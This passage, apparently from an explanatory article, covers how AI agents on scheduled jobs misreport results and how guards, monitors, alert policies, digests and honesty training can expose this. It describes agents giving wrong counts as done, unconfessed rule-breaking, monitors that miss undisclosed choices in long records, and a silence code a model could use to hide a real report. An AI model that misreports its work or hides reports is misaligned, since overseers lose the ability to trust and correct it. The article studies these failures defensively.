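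Newer models also needed protection. Without it, three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs. A warning cut that to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other two still gave wrong answers in 54% and 63% of runs. With SilentGuard, no version gave wrong counts in more than 1.4% of runs. The researchers ran these tests on a company's internal platform and can't release the logs, so outsiders can't recheck the counts.

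SilentGuard achieved its low error rate mostly by refusing to answer. When there was a fault, correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4% of runs. If a quarter of requests hit a fault, an unprotected agent would answer 90% of all requests, and about a quarter of its answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67%, with 3.3% wrong. The user would get less work done, but most of the remaining failures would be visible.

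The test can't detect a fault that leaves the sums intact. On six kinds of fault the researchers invented after finishing the design, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. They also tried software that recounted by another route and passed on the repaired number. Of 216 answers, it got 79 right, compared with SilentGuard's 41. But it got 102 wrong and marked 49 of those as verified, which gives a user even less reason to question them than an ordinary "done" would.

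An agent can sometimes correct a faulty request instead of refusing. When the researchers gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from checking each request against the service's published list of filters, so the agent learned immediately when a filter didn't exist and could correct the request.

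### Showing the user what the agent decided

An agent may meet every written requirement and still do something the user doesn't want. The user can catch this only if she knows which choices the agent made for her. For example, the shop's agent could report that it refunded 11 opened items in full because its instructions contain no restocking fee, and link to the orders so that the owner could spot the mistake in seconds.

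Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a second language model can pick out such choices. They had eight models act as monitors on three sets of 100 software examples. In one set, they had deleted requirements from a program's description, and the monitor had to identify the behaviour that the description no longer covered. In another, they had changed five documented behaviours in each program in ways that its existing tests didn't detect.

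The remaining set consists of records of real sessions with coding agents, each cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to find the decision the user was about to object to and cite the evidence for it. In one example, the agent's clean-up step risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Monitors that read the plain record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. The researchers also wrote a program that links each request to the agent's actions and reply, and groups them by task before the monitor reads them. This helped all eight models, but raised the average only from about 51% to 56%. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, reached only 61%.

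The models did worse on long records. For three of them, the average score without the program's help fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The program added about 11 percentage points in the long sessions. Overnight jobs are likely to produce long records, so the monitor is weakest on work that users have not seen and most need it to check.

This measure also doesn't penalize a monitor for citing irrelevant evidence. A report could score well even if it listed the crucial choice among twenty harmless ones, where a reader might miss it.

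Sun and colleagues then added their review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on problems that others had documented. Codex disclosed none of the five key issues on its own and all of them with the review. In one task, a connection check for an outside service had passed only because the software reused a stored reply. With the review, Codex told the user that nobody had tested the live connection. These cases were chosen, so they illustrate the review's use but can't show how often it works.

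The scores also measure only what the monitor finds, and the user still has to read the report and judge it correctly. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an interface for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. A report of choices may work better because users would judge it against their own wishes, which they know better than the agent does. This needs testing with users.

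### When to interrupt

Somebody has to decide which findings from these checks justify a message. The more certain an agent must be before it sends one, the fewer false alarms it raises and the more failures it hides. The table shows three invented policies over 1,000 nights, with failures on 100 of them.

| The agent sends a notice | Genuine notices | False notices | Hidden failures | Silent nights that were successes |
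|---|---|---|---|---|
| When nearly certain of a problem | 50 | 9 | 50 | 94.7% |
| When it suspects a problem | 80 | 45 | 20 | 97.7% |
| At the slightest doubt | 95 | 270 | 5 | 99.2% |

If the owner spends five minutes on each notice and loses two hours to each hidden failure, the three policies take about 105, 50 and 40 hours of her time, so the agent that sends the most notices is best. If she loses only half an hour to each hidden failure, the totals are about 30, 20 and 33 hours, and the middle policy is best.

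This assumes that she looks into every notice. Under the last policy, only about one notice in four reports a real failure, and most of the alarm experiments found that false alarms make people respond less readily. If she ignored half the notices at random, she would miss around 50 failures, about as many as with the quietest agent, and would still receive hundreds of messages.

Some software sends notices only for exceptions. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* describes a mode in which Hermes runs an ordinary script on a schedule, without a language model, and passes on whatever the script prints. If the script prints nothing, the user gets no message. This is cheap and predictable, and it works well for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a disk is nearly full. But if the scheduler stops, the user also gets no message, and can't tell this from a disk with plenty of room.

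Software can also detect a problem without notifying the user. According to OpenClaw's *Automations (cron)*, a scheduled job that has somewhere to send alerts triggers one by default only after two failures in a row. This spares users a message about every passing fault, but it can delay the alert for a nightly job by a day unless a retry comes sooner. If each night's run had an independent 10% chance of failing and there were no retries, 81% of failures would fall between two successes and never trigger an alert. The shop owner should adjust the alert policy, which users can set for each job.

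An agent can run a job and still fail to deliver the result. OpenClaw keeps separate records of whether a job ran, whether its result reached the user and whether the whole request was completed. In Hermes, a job whose delivery fails still runs but sends nothing, according to Nous Research's *Cron Troubleshooting*. Hermes also suppresses any answer that includes its code for silence, so a model can hide a real report by adding the code to it.

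A scheduled digest avoids some of these problems. In one example from Nous Research's *Automation Templates*, an agent sorts a software project's new problem reports at 2 a.m. every night and sends the team a summary. Because a digest comes whether or not anything went wrong, a missing one is a warning, and the user does the job of the program that watches for the heartbeat. Digests also limit interruptions, as the batched notifications did in the phone experiment by Fitz and colleagues.

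The daily digest should give figures instead of repeating the same reassuring sentence, so that the owner can see, for example, that 80 requests came in and only 40 refunds went out. Urgent problems still need an immediate notice. If an agent starts refunding the wrong customers at two, the owner shouldn't have to wait for a digest at eight to find out.

Users want less detail as an agent proves reliable. An agent can safely leave out its account of routine steps, which few people read, but it should still report the totals and the choices it made itself.

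### What developers ask of their models

Software can withhold a number, but the model usually writes the closing message, so its training matters too. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. The January 2026 version asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and about its mistakes. It also lets Claude report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, which Anthropic much prefers to Claude getting around a safeguard to finish.

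The constitution also covers partial effort. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz summarises the rule as being transparent about holding back, and thinks it is a good rule for people too. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution's preface that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, the company asks models to be open about their actions, especially any that a user might find surprising or objectionable. A model that isn't fully following its instructions should at least make that clear. Under either company's rules, an agent that knows the hole in its metal sleeve is too short shouldn't say the part is done.

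These rules can only help an agent report failures it has noticed. They also compete with whatever else training rewards, which may include answers that only sound finished.

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove that conflict in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). They trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate "confession", an account of how well it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure in it didn't reduce the reward for the answer. The model therefore had nothing to gain from leaving a shortcut out of its confession, even if the shortcut had earned the answer a better score.

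In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because that figure counts all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. A confession can't include an error that the model never detected, and it helps the user only if the software shows it to her or acts on it.

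### The nightly refunds

The shop owner could ask for a short summary at eight every morning instead of hearing only about problems. A service outside her computer would text her if it received no signal by half past four. Because the warning would go to her phone, the mail filter couldn't block both it and the summary.

During the job, the agent's software would not let the agent report "done" until it had looked up every refund in the payment provider's records. The software would also compare the number of requests with a total from the order system. If the two differed, the summary would give the total as undetermined. Refunds above a limit set by the user would wait for her approval, since refunded money is hard to get back.

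A typical summary might show that of 80 requests, the provider paid 74 and rejected 4, and the agent left 2 open because it couldn't confirm the order. Below that, it would list decisions her instructions didn't cover, such as the missing restocking fee.

| What goes wrong | How she finds out |
|---|---|
| The computer restarts and the job never begins | The outside service sends a text message, and no summary comes |
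| The provider rejects half the refunds | The lookup shows them as unpaid |
| The summary goes to the spam folder | She misses it at eight |
| The agent receives only 50 of 80 requests | The total from the order system doesn't match |
| The agent charges no restocking fee | The summary lists the choice, if the agent or its monitor recognises it as one |
| A refund to a closed account bounces days later | A second lookup a week later finds it |

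The fifth row is the weakest because if neither the agent nor the monitor recognises the missing fee as a choice, every other check passes and the summary looks normal. The owner can guard against this by opening a few random refunds each day and comparing them with what she would have done. This takes a few minutes and is the only check here that depends on neither the agent nor her written instructions.

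She also needs to know that the warnings work before she relies on them. Once a month, she could stop the job from starting and see whether the text message arrives, or add a test request with a closed account and see whether the summary reports it. Wu found the 67 empty checks in much the same way.
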